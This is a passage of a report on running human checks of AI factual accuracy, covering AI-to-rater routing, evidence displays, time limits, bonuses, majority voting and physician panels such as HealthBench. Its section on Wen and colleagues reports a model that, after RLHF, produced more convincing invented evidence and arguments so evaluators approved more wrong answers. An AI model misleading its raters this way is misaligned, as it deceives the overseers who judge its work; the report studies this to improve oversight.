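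In all three studies, opposing arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI. This helped when the AI was wrong, but in the two fact-checking studies people also lost some or all of the benefit of the AI's help when it was right. Jain and colleagues note that earlier experiments found benefits from AI debate mainly when the debaters had information that the human judge lacked. A rater who can search the web or read the quotations has access to that information, so for factual checking the quotations seem a better use of screen space than opposing arguments.

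### Does the 91.3% hold up?

In the study's main result, routing combined with evidence-only assistance reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone. To get the 91.3% figure, Jain and colleagues reran the evidence-only task with 264 people and used their majority vote, which was right 84.5% of the time, on the 280 uncertain sentences.

The two figures for routing come from different groups of raters. The 89.3% figure uses unaided raters who did the task in the first wave. Jain and colleagues opened the later task to everyone who had taken part since, so many of the assisted raters had practised. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of the quotations and of experience.

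A third wave gave a fairer comparison, because raters from the same pool worked at the same time with and without help.

| Who labelled the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| First wave, no AI help | 89.3% |
| Later task, evidence only, many practised raters | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no AI help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence only | 90.5% |
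| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

In the later wave, evidence-only assistance raised accuracy by 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. Unaided raters' individual accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first wave. Full help with a confidence score significantly reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

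Jain and colleagues favour practice as the explanation, and they mention that some raters had also worked on other teams' factuality tasks. But they compared waves of raters rather than following individuals, so weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. Either way, the benefit of quotations in the earlier experiment may apply only to inexperienced raters.

The 62% threshold is another reason for caution. Jain and colleagues chose it because routing accuracy was among the highest there, then reported accuracy on the same sentences. A threshold chosen this way fits chance patterns in one dataset and will usually do a little worse on new items. The best thresholds in the third wave were similar, between 62% and 72%, but that wave reused the 1,918 sentences and the AI labels, so it wasn't an independent check.

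The advantage of routing over the AI alone is better supported than the advantage of assistance. Routing beat the AI alone in both waves of unaided raters, by 1.6 and 2.6 points.

### Should the AI's estimate go to the rater at all?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did test its routing rule on new participants. People recruited through Prolific judged whether statements written from Wikipedia were true, and 65% were. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, gave only a probability that each statement was true, with no reasons or quotations. The researchers adjusted this probability to make it well calibrated. Participants could search Google and saw the right answer after each statement.

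Suppose the AI's estimate is $x$. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when $x$ is above 50% and false otherwise, so it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. Let $V(x)$ be the chance that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. A person should decide whenever

$$V(x) > \max(x,\, 1-x)$$

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, which gave the researchers an estimate of $V$.

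| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Person right | AI alone right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI.

The same function determines how much of the AI's estimate to reveal. Blurring the estimates, perhaps to keep raters from making less effort when the AI is sure, reduces accuracy if $V$ is convex (curved upwards, like a valley). Raters then do better on average if they see 24% for one statement and 81% for another than if they see a figure in the middle for both. The estimated $V$ was approximately convex, so the best policy was to show the exact estimate on every item left to people. $V$ was also nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so the researchers predicted that showing the estimate on items in that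 range would make almost no difference.

They then recruited 2,000 more people to test five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, no AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimate levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (calculated, not one of the five) | 73.3% |
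| AI decides confident items, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident items, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

All the first-stage predictions were within 1.6 points of these results. Routing beat both the AI alone and people who saw every estimate. On the items left to people, the AI's estimate added 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

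The six-point gain in the ten-group experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it came from quotations, which are a different kind of help. A rater learns almost nothing about a statement from an estimate of 57%, whereas a quotation may settle it even if the AI was undecided. However, quotations also added only 0.2 points in the third wave of the DeepMind study, so both studies suggest that competent raters gain little from AI help on items where the AI is unsure.

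People can both underweight AI advice and follow it when it is wrong, as the raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that their participants gave the advice too little weight, while Jain and colleagues found raters following wrong verdicts. The form of the advice also matters, since a bare number is easier to set aside than an argument with quotations.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the under-use of the AI to participants' overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements that participants said were certainly false, 29% were true. In a model of how participants combined their research with the AI's estimate, correcting this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI raised it by 0.1. Raters therefore need to know how often their own quick searches mislead them, rather than be told to trust the AI more.

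### What happens as checkers improve

Both experiments used AI models from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much routing would help with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. They asked it for probabilities on 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to estimates as they had in 2024.

| AI model | AI alone | Best routing | Items left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
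| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People would still handle about one item in seven but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If they decided every item with Sol's estimate on screen, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than with no human input.

The figures for Sol are predictions, and errors in the reference labels may matter as much as the differences between arrangements. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database's label. The label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them, and Sol was wrong on the other eight. If those proportions hold for the other disagreements, Sol was right considerably more than 86.4% of the time, and some of the credit that people receive for overruling an AI may come from repeating the database's mistakes.

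The half-point figure can't be assumed to hold for chatbot answers, because it comes from short statements about Wikipedia topics, which suit a model with web search. People might have more to correct in answers on obscure or recent topics, if they can find the evidence.

### Deferring when one doesn't know

People working with AI have sometimes done better than either alone. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question an AI model did better on difficult exam questions than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

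Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for *Confirmation bias* and found signs that people used a simpler strategy on the factual questions. They may have answered from memory when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. People who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than people who answered wrongly (5.6), and those who sent no messages did best. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy.

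It is easy to see why this strategy would work. If a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and the model is right on a share $m$ of the others, their joint accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,m$$

If the person knows the answer to 20% of items ($k$) and the model is right on 70% ($m$), their joint accuracy is 76%, which is higher than either alone. With a model that is right on 95% of items, joint accuracy is 96%. But if what the person knows is unrelated to what the model gets wrong, the person catches only 20% of the model's errors in both cases. A project that judged its raters by accuracy would see a small gain in each case and might not notice that they were approving the other 80% of the errors.

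To test whether people could do more than defer to the AI, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to work on 48 questions each, in the same four specialised fields. For each question, the freelancers recorded their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer, revised the estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

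The final answers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people's research did not improve overall accuracy. It also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many people took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

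The suggestions were poor, which may explain why they didn't help. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The subjects were also unusually hard to research. A rater checking a date or a place would more often find a source that contradicts the AI, so this experiment is a better guide to specialised answers than to ordinary factual claims, for which it probably exaggerates the problem.

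### Do people with AI help usually beat the AI?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the preprint, the difference was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is small by convention.

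The average covers many kinds of task, few of them fact-checking, so the breakdown by whether people or the AI did better alone is more useful here. When people did better, combining them with the AI improved on their results, but when the AI did better, adding people made the results worse. Routing applies this finding by giving people the items on which they still do better and leaving the others to the AI.

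More recent experiments don't seem to have reversed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis using AI agents that find and screen new studies and extract their data with almost no human help. It reports a difference of −0.35 among experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents could have misread the studies, so the larger figure isn't firm evidence that the losses have grown.

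These comparisons all measure AI help against the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. For a project that has no access to a strong checker, or that must have a person make the final decision, the baseline is the unaided rater. AI help improved on that baseline in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where seeing the AI's estimate raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

### Rules for showing help and routing items

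Before choosing AI help, the manager should measure where raters beat the AI. In a pilot, the manager can have the AI checker and a group of unaided raters check the same few hundred items with trustworthy labels, then compare their accuracy at each level of confidence. If the raters are never ahead, the experiments above give little reason to expect AI help to put them ahead. The AI's own labels would then be the most accurate, although items labelled by an AI cannot be used to test that AI.

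The manager should choose the threshold on one set of items and measure accuracy on another. Agarwal and colleagues had to predict their results before testing them on new people, so their small gains from routing are more convincing than a larger gain measured once. The manager should also reset the threshold when the checker changes, since a better model will be more accurate than the raters on more items.

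Raters should see search results and exact quotations, but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The reason is more to avoid harm than to raise accuracy. Quotations stopped helping practised raters, while full help with a confidence score made their ratings worse. The AI's opinion also affects the label less when raters see quotations.

Warning raters that the AI's verdict may be wrong is not an adequate replacement for leaving the verdict out. In the DeepMind study, the screens told raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, and a note beside the verdict said it "could be incorrect". Raters still over-relied on it, even though they were offered a bonus for accurate answers.

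If raters must see a verdict, they should record their own answer first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of step reduced over-reliance, but they didn't test it. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* recorded an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer and still grew more confident in its mistakes, so the step alone doesn't protect the final label. Statistically combining the person's estimate with the AI's also gains little over routing. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the combination reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for routing.

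Recording raters' answers before they see the AI's verdict is useful mainly for measuring how the verdict affects them. Suppose 100 items have trusted labels, and raters change 12 answers after seeing the verdict, eight from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The verdict helped overall, but it also led raters to abandon four correct answers. The original answers also give the project labels that the verdict didn't influence, provided the raters hadn't already seen other parts of the AI's output.

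Raters should find out when they are wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Studies that gave participants feedback on their answers tended to show better results from combining people with AI. AI explanations were associated with gains in studies with feedback and losses in studies without it. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns, and participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study remained overconfident despite feedback on every statement. Still, it takes little work to mix in items with known answers and show raters whether they got them right.

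The manager should repeat the comparison between aided and unaided raters during a long project. In the DeepMind study, AI help that had seemed useful gave almost no benefit to a later wave of raters, so a project that had tested it only once would have kept using it. Having a small group that always works without AI help makes the comparison possible at any time.

Finally, people should check a random sample of the items left to the AI, because most of the errors that remain after routing are there. Raters were less accurate than the AI on those items, so the sample should go to the best available checkers rather than the ordinary queue.

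## Setting time limits, pay and the number of raters

A manager has to decide how many minutes to allow for each item, what to pay, and how many raters should label it. In experiments, spending more on any of these improved the labels only under certain conditions.

### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often well-paid raters go wrong under a time limit. They hired 35 people through Upwork, all native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For each item, raters saw a passage of roughly 4,000 words, a question with two possible answers, and an AI model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 otherwise.

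The researchers ran the test on a small model before and after RLHF. In one version of the training, the reward came from a model that predicted whether people would accept answers to this kind of question. In the other, it came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Model that evaluators judged | Wrong decisions | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on predicted acceptance | 42.9% | 41.0% |
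| After training on predicted acceptance | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Before training on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| After training on Chatbot Arena votes | 48.2% | 70.2% |

Someone guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. The evaluators did only a little better than that before the training, and in one case did worse after it. The model's answers had barely become more accurate, but its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

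Low pay doesn't explain these results. An evaluator who was right 57.1% of the time earned $2.36 per decision on average, or about $47 an hour at three minutes per decision. Low effort doesn't seem to explain them either, since evaluators used the full three minutes with both versions of the model.

That suggests the limit was too short, but Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same three minutes, so the study can't show what effect more time would have had. In a separate test, they gave ten students ten minutes to judge a computer program, which the students could run. The students were wrong 31.3% of the time before training and 45.7% after. Because the people and the task were both different, comparing the two tests doesn't show whether the extra seven minutes helped.

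### Experiments that varied the time

The passages and questions in that study came from *QuALITY*, a reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave to people in two versions. In one, people read a question with four possible answers and then had 45 seconds to search the passage. In the other, they read the whole passage at their own pace and answered all 20 questions about it, which took about 50 to 60 minutes.

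| | 45 seconds per question | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People per question | 5 | 3 |
| Questions that most of them answered correctly | about 50% | 93.5% |
| Pay per person for each question | $0.33 | $0.73 |

The comparison favours the untimed readers, because other untimed readers supplied the reference labels and the researchers kept only questions on which those readers mostly agreed. But this can't fully explain a gap of more than 40 points. Each untimed answer cost a little over twice as much as a timed one.

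Fifty to sixty minutes for 20 questions is only two and a half to three minutes per question, about as long as Wen and colleagues allowed. The untimed readers could read everything at that pace because they read each passage once and used it for 20 questions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had to deal with arguments for wrong answers, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, a project can get more from the same hours by giving one rater all the claims that depend on the same source.

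A smaller change in time had little effect on accuracy in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The study used similar passages and gave a pilot group 60, 90 or 120 seconds to choose between two answers. People were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. The longer limits helped most when people had only the passage, without selected quotations.

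In the main experiment, 194 workers had 90 seconds, and the median worker finished in 54 to 69 seconds depending on the material. Parrish and colleagues concede that even 120 seconds may have been too short. Nobody can read 4,000 words in one or two minutes, so all the groups were probably skimming and searching for keywords. Extra time may help only when it lets raters do something they couldn't do before, such as read the source or, when checking a claim on the web, open a second page if the first doesn't settle the question.

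### Slow raters are not reliably better raters

Several studies have compared slow raters with fast ones, which a project can do with data it already has, and found weak relationships between time and performance. In the experiment with ChatGPT explanations, Si and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between time and accuracy. Among people who saw a single explanation it was −0.539, so those who took longer tended to do worse, though the group had only 16 members. Parrish and colleagues found no significant correlation. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), in which workers marked what happened in videos, reported that time correlated at 0.227 with recall and 0.036 with precision.

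These correlations don't measure what a longer limit would do, because nobody assigned the raters to spend more time. A rater may be slow because they are careful, the item is hard, or they are confused. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) studied workers who matched names in a text to web pages about the right person or place. Slower workers were more accurate on some items, less accurate on others, and no different on the rest. With an ambiguous name such as "Southern Avenue", a worker may need to open the page and check.

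Time spent is therefore a poor measure of a rater's quality, except at the extremes. The same study found that the very fastest and very slowest judgments were less accurate, so a manager could reasonably recheck labels submitted faster than anyone could have opened a source.

Time limits also affect whether people want the work. According to *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), workers who classified images under a time limit stayed accurate and preferred shorter limits to longer ones. This may not hold for fact-checking, since checking a date takes longer than recognising a dog in a photo.

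### How long to plan for

The time raters took when nobody hurried them is the best guide to a realistic time limit. Jain and colleagues told raters to put quality before quantity, and they report how many sentences people labelled per hour in each wave of the DeepMind study.

| Wave | Sentences | AI help | Sentences per hour | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 | 2.4 |
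| Ten groups | AI unsure or moderately sure | Nine of ten groups | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Evidence-only rerun | AI unsure or moderately sure | Search results and quotations | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Third | All 1,918 | Three of four groups | 13.0 | 4.6 |

Harder sentences explain some of the difference between the first wave and the next two. But Jain and colleagues also found that raters given any kind of help spent longer per sentence than unaided raters did on the same sentences. Raters given only search results took the longest, which suggests that they didn't ignore the results, although the results didn't improve their accuracy.

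Other studies found that AI help saves time. Si and colleagues' raters were more than twice as fast with ChatGPT's explanation as with ten paragraphs. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that workers who read LLM summaries of the evidence performed about as well as workers who read the evidence itself, and were faster and cheaper. In both studies the help replaced a longer text, while in the DeepMind study it came on top of whatever searching raters would have done anyway. Budgets should include extra minutes for help that adds to raters' searching until a pilot shows otherwise.

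Experts are not much faster. The clinicians who checked hospital records for VeriFact took 2.4 minutes per label. The academics in the study by Kamoi and colleagues took about six minutes per answer, although the answers averaged just 75 to 168 tokens, or roughly 50 to 130 words. A second annotator verified each label. When the researchers tested three annotators on a fresh sample of 35 answers of each type, the share of errors the annotators caught ranged from 81.8% in the hardest set to 100%.

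Three to five minutes per claim seems like a sensible starting time limit for claims that a rater can check on the web. The answers in Factcheck-Bench contained about seven claims on average. At four minutes per claim, checking one answer would take almost half an hour.

A manager can refine the estimate by running a pilot with no time limit, then setting the limit somewhat above the time most raters needed. Raters speed up with practice, as the study of evidence summaries found, so estimates based on the first hour will be too high for a long project.

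### What a bonus for accuracy bought

Jain and colleagues tested whether a bonus would make raters more accurate. Some raters could double their hourly pay if they labelled at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

| What raters saw | Sentences | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
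| No AI help | All 280 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| No AI help | Those the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Search results and quotations | All 280 | 73.3% | 72.4% |

The 1.6-point gain for unaided raters could easily be chance. The 5.7-point gain on sentences the AI got wrong was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it implies that accuracy on the other sentences fell by about a point. If the bonus had simply made raters more careful, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of sentence. Jain and colleagues suggest that extra effort may have mattered more on the sentences the AI got wrong because those were harder, but one borderline result among several comparisons is weak support for that.

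The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even when they could earn double pay. The bonus also slowed raters down by about the same amount for each kind of help, so the project would have paid more per hour for fewer labels, with no clear gain in accuracy.

The bonus design may be part of the reason. A rater who is right 70% of the time has about a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six sentences right, but only a 16% chance of getting at least 12 out of 14, about an hour's work in that study. An ordinary rater would therefore do better by stopping early, and one who expected to miss the target had no reason to try harder.

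Paying for each correct decision avoids this problem, because every item counts. Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer. To do the same, a factual-checking project needs items whose answers it already knows. It can mix these unannounced into the ordinary work and pay the bonus on them alone. These items should contain subtle errors. Parrish and colleagues made about 10% of their questions easy enough for any attentive person to answer, and only 6.2% of workers were removed for failing them. Such questions catch people who click at random, but not people who read carefully and never look anything up.

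Pang and colleagues paid untimed readers a $0.50 bonus when their answer matched the most common answer among the other workers and the question's author. This works when a careful reader can find the answer in the passage. But if most raters approved a false claim, the same rule would pay them and deny the bonus to anyone who caught the error.

Some projects also base pay on raters' stated confidence, which can encourage them to overstate it. In the programming test, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct decision with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. If $p$ is the chance that the decision is correct, the expected payments are $1 + 8p$ and $2 + 2p$, so claiming 100% confidence pays more on average than claiming 75% whenever $p$ is above one in six. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering 50%, but they acknowledge the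 problem and warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

A payment rule that rewards honesty is

$$\text{pay} = B\left(1 - (r - x)^2\right)$$

where $B$ is the maximum payment, $r$ is the stated confidence, and $x$ is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The expected payment is highest when $r$ equals $p$, so a rater earns most by reporting the confidence they really have.

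### How many people should label each claim

Adding raters is the easiest way to spend more, because it needs no training and no redesign. If $n$ raters work independently and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right (for odd $n$) is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three raters each judge correctly 75% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right 42.2% of the time and exactly two are right another 42.2%, so the majority is right 84.4% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

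Majority voting helps real raters less than it would help independent ones. In the first wave of the DeepMind study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. The majority was right 80.6% of the time according to the paper's main text and 84.7% according to its appendix. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both figures are well below the 89.6% that a majority of just five independent raters would reach. In the third wave, with about 3.6 ratings per sentence, majority voting raised accuracy from 82.7% to 85.8%, while three independent raters would have reached 92%.

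The formula fails because raters' mistakes aren't independent. A widespread myth or a hard-to-find source leads many raters to the same mistake. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the claims and 35% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 75%.

| Raters per claim | Independent raters, all claims equally hard | A fifth of the claims mislead most raters |
|---|---|---|
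| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 80.0% |

In the right-hand column, voting corrects raters' scattered mistakes on the easier claims but lowers accuracy on the hard ones. Using seven raters instead of five barely improves accuracy, and a very large crowd would get every misleading claim wrong.

Voting helped on hard sentences in the DeepMind study. When Jain and colleagues reran the evidence-only task, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences and the majority 84.5%, a gain of about nine points. The paper gives two figures for the gain in the first wave, 5.5 points in the main text and 9.6 in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the quotations made voting more useful.

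Raters who share one set of sources can make more similar mistakes, as seems to have happened with the crowdworkers who reviewed other people's links in the study by Resnick and colleagues. Raters should therefore label without seeing one another's answers, and preferably run their own searches.

### When the majority misses the error

Even with independent raters, a majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single rater. Most raters in the studies above approved too many false statements, and if each rater misses more than half of the errors, the majority misses even more.

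Suppose 1,000 claims include 100 false ones, and each of three independent raters catches 40% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. The project can mark a claim false when at least one rater flags it, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

| Rule for marking a claim false | False claims caught (of 100) | True claims marked false (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
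| One rater working alone | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| Any of three objects | 78 | 244 | 73% |
| At least two of three object | 35 | 25 | 91% |
| All three object | 6 | 1 | 91% |

The majority rule raises accuracy by six points but catches five fewer errors, so a manager who compared only accuracy would conclude that three raters had improved the labels. Marking an error whenever any rater objects nearly doubles recall, but three out of four of those marks are wrong, so this rule is useful only if someone checks them afterwards.

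After the model was trained on predicted acceptance, the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved 65.1% of its wrong answers. If three such evaluators voted independently on each wrong answer, the majority would approve about 72% of them. With five, it would approve about 77%.

Keeping every rater's label, not just the majority's, lets the project change the rule for combining them later. It also shows which claims only one rater objected to, and these are a good place to look for errors the majority missed.

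### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a project has $3,000 to check the same 1,000 claims. One rater who earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes per claim costs $1,000. The project could spend the full $3,000 on more raters, more time per claim or better-trained raters. To compare these plans, assume a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm. The single rater misses 60 errors and raises 90 false alarms, so the harm score is 5 × 60 + 90 = 390.

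Three raters at three minutes each use up the budget. With a majority vote, they miss 65 errors and raise 25 false alarms, for a harm score of 350. If one objection is enough, they miss 22 errors and raise 244 false alarms, for a score of 354. Tripling the cost reduces the harm by about a tenth, and raters who tend to miss the same errors would do worse.

One rater could spend nine minutes on each claim. If the false alarm rate stayed at 10%, this rater would need to catch 48 errors instead of 40 to match the majority vote. That modest improvement is likely if three minutes is too short for raters to open a source. But if raters already finish early, as most did in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the extra six minutes may not help.

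The project could first test applicants to find better-trained raters. Pang and colleagues paid 148 candidates $5 each for a reading test and another $5 to each of the 45 who passed, a total of $965. Spending the same here would leave about $2,000, enough to pay one rater $30 an hour for four minutes per claim. These raters would also need to catch 48 errors to match the vote.

Selecting raters carefully seems more likely to achieve that than extra minutes alone. The four raters picked from 23 candidates for the GenAudit study found most of the wrong words unaided, and Upwork freelancers were far more critical of story summaries than Mechanical Turk workers were. Parrish and colleagues also found that workers who did well with one kind of material tended to do well with others, so a test can identify people worth keeping. The test has to resemble the job, though, because reading comprehension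 and judging sources are different skills. None of these studies compared selection, time and extra raters at equal cost.

The budget also allows a mixture. Two ordinary raters label every claim for $2,000, and an expert who earns $50 an hour spends five minutes on each claim that either rater marked false. The raters would mark 64 false claims and 171 true ones as false, so the expert's work would cost $979. If the expert confirms 90% of the real errors and wrongly confirms 5% of the true claims, the project catches 58 errors and raises nine false alarms. Its score is 219, the best of the four plans under these assumptions.

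The result also holds under the pessimistic assumption that the two raters make exactly the same marks. The second rater would then add nothing, and the expert would review 130 claims and confirm 36 errors. The score would be about 325, still better than the 350 that three independent raters achieved by voting. Under either assumption, the expert never sees the errors that both raters approved.

A manager should replace the assumed rates with measured ones before spending the money. In a pilot, separate groups of raters can label the same claims, whose correct answers are known, under each plan, and the manager can compare recall and false alarms. Small pilots can mislead, because detecting a rise in recall from 40% to 50% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 385 judgments of false claims per group. The number is higher if several raters judge the same claim,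 because their judgments provide less information than the same number spread over different claims.

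## Running physician panels on medical answers

The best plan for the $3,000 budget relied on an expert who confirmed most real errors and rejected most false alarms. That assumption may not hold for medical answers, because doctors often disagree about whether an answer is wrong. Anyone running a physician panel has to decide which doctors to recruit, what rubric to give them, whether they can look things up, and how to settle their disagreements.

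### From Med-PaLM to HealthBench

Early panels rated whole answers. Singhal and colleagues, who built Google's Med-PaLM models, had physicians compare AI answers with clinicians' answers on several qualities. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians preferred the AI's answers on most of those qualities. Such preferences don't show which statements, if any, are false.

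For HealthBench, released in 2025, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer to each of 5,000 health conversations should and shouldn't say. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were generated by AI and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses.

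Each criterion carries points $p_i$, which are positive for desirable content and negative for errors or safety risks. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}$$

Suppose a patient asks what to expect from amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle. Two answers would score as follows on an invented rubric with three criteria.

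| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call the clinic about bleeding or leaking fluid | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that mild cramping can be normal | +4 | Met | Met |
| Calls vaginal bleeding normal | −6 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | −17% | 100% |

Answer B would still score 100% if it also said, wrongly, that patients lie with their feet in stirrups, because no criterion mentions stirrups. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, cite earlier research that also found that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated. A rubric is good at catching omissions and known dangers, but anyone counting factual errors still has to check the answer's claims directly.

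OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It contains 525 cases based on clinicians' professional queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and its scoring adjusts for answer length, which can influence automated graders. OpenMFM's summary for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review.

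The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on this test, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI built both the model and the test, and a higher rubric score doesn't show that the model's answers contained fewer false statements.

### Choosing the doctors

HealthBench's data show no clear benefit from matching questions to physicians' specialties, such as giving heart questions to cardiologists. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed about as often when they graded answers within their own specialty as when they graded others. The test was weak because OpenAI had anonymised the physicians, so the researchers had to guess each one's specialty from the cases they had graded. Disagreement also varied little between medical fields, and none of 300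 pairs of specialties differed significantly.

The country where the doctors practise can affect which answers they should mark as correct. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and found criteria that assumed foreign emergency numbers, insurance rules and drugs. One criterion about cough syrup would have penalised a correct statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The researchers graded AI answers with both the translated and the adapted criteria, and the verdicts differed for 17.7% of the criteria they had changed. Grading the same answers again with the same criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so chance explains some but not most of the difference.

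A panel should include doctors who practise where the patients live. A specialist is probably worth the extra cost only for questions that a general practitioner would refer to one.

### Writing the rubric

Hisada and colleagues reduced the work of writing a rubric by starting from an AI draft:

1. GPT-5.5 with web search proposed changes to each criterion and cited Japanese sources for them.
2. A specialist reviewed the whole case and could accept the draft, keep the plain translation, rewrite the criterion or delete it.
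3. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing which criteria came from the AI.
4. The research team, led by its physician members, settled the remaining objections.

Specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, and both reviewers approved 93.6% without changes. The drafts may have been good, or doctors may tend to accept plausible text when they have a lot to read. Reviewers objected to 5.0% of the AI drafts that specialists had accepted and to 14.1% of the criteria that specialists had left as plain translations, so they were at least not approving everything at the same rate.

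The same two physicians also judged whether an AI answer met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of these judgments (kappa 0.51), compared with 93.7% of their earlier judgments about the criteria for a good answer.

A rubric should therefore include examples of answers that just meet each criterion and answers that just fail it. It also helps to add missing details to the question before doctors see it. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Both kinds of uncertainty together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding details such as the patient's age and medications will help doctors agree on some cases but won't remove most disputes.

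### How HealthBench compared its AI grader with physicians

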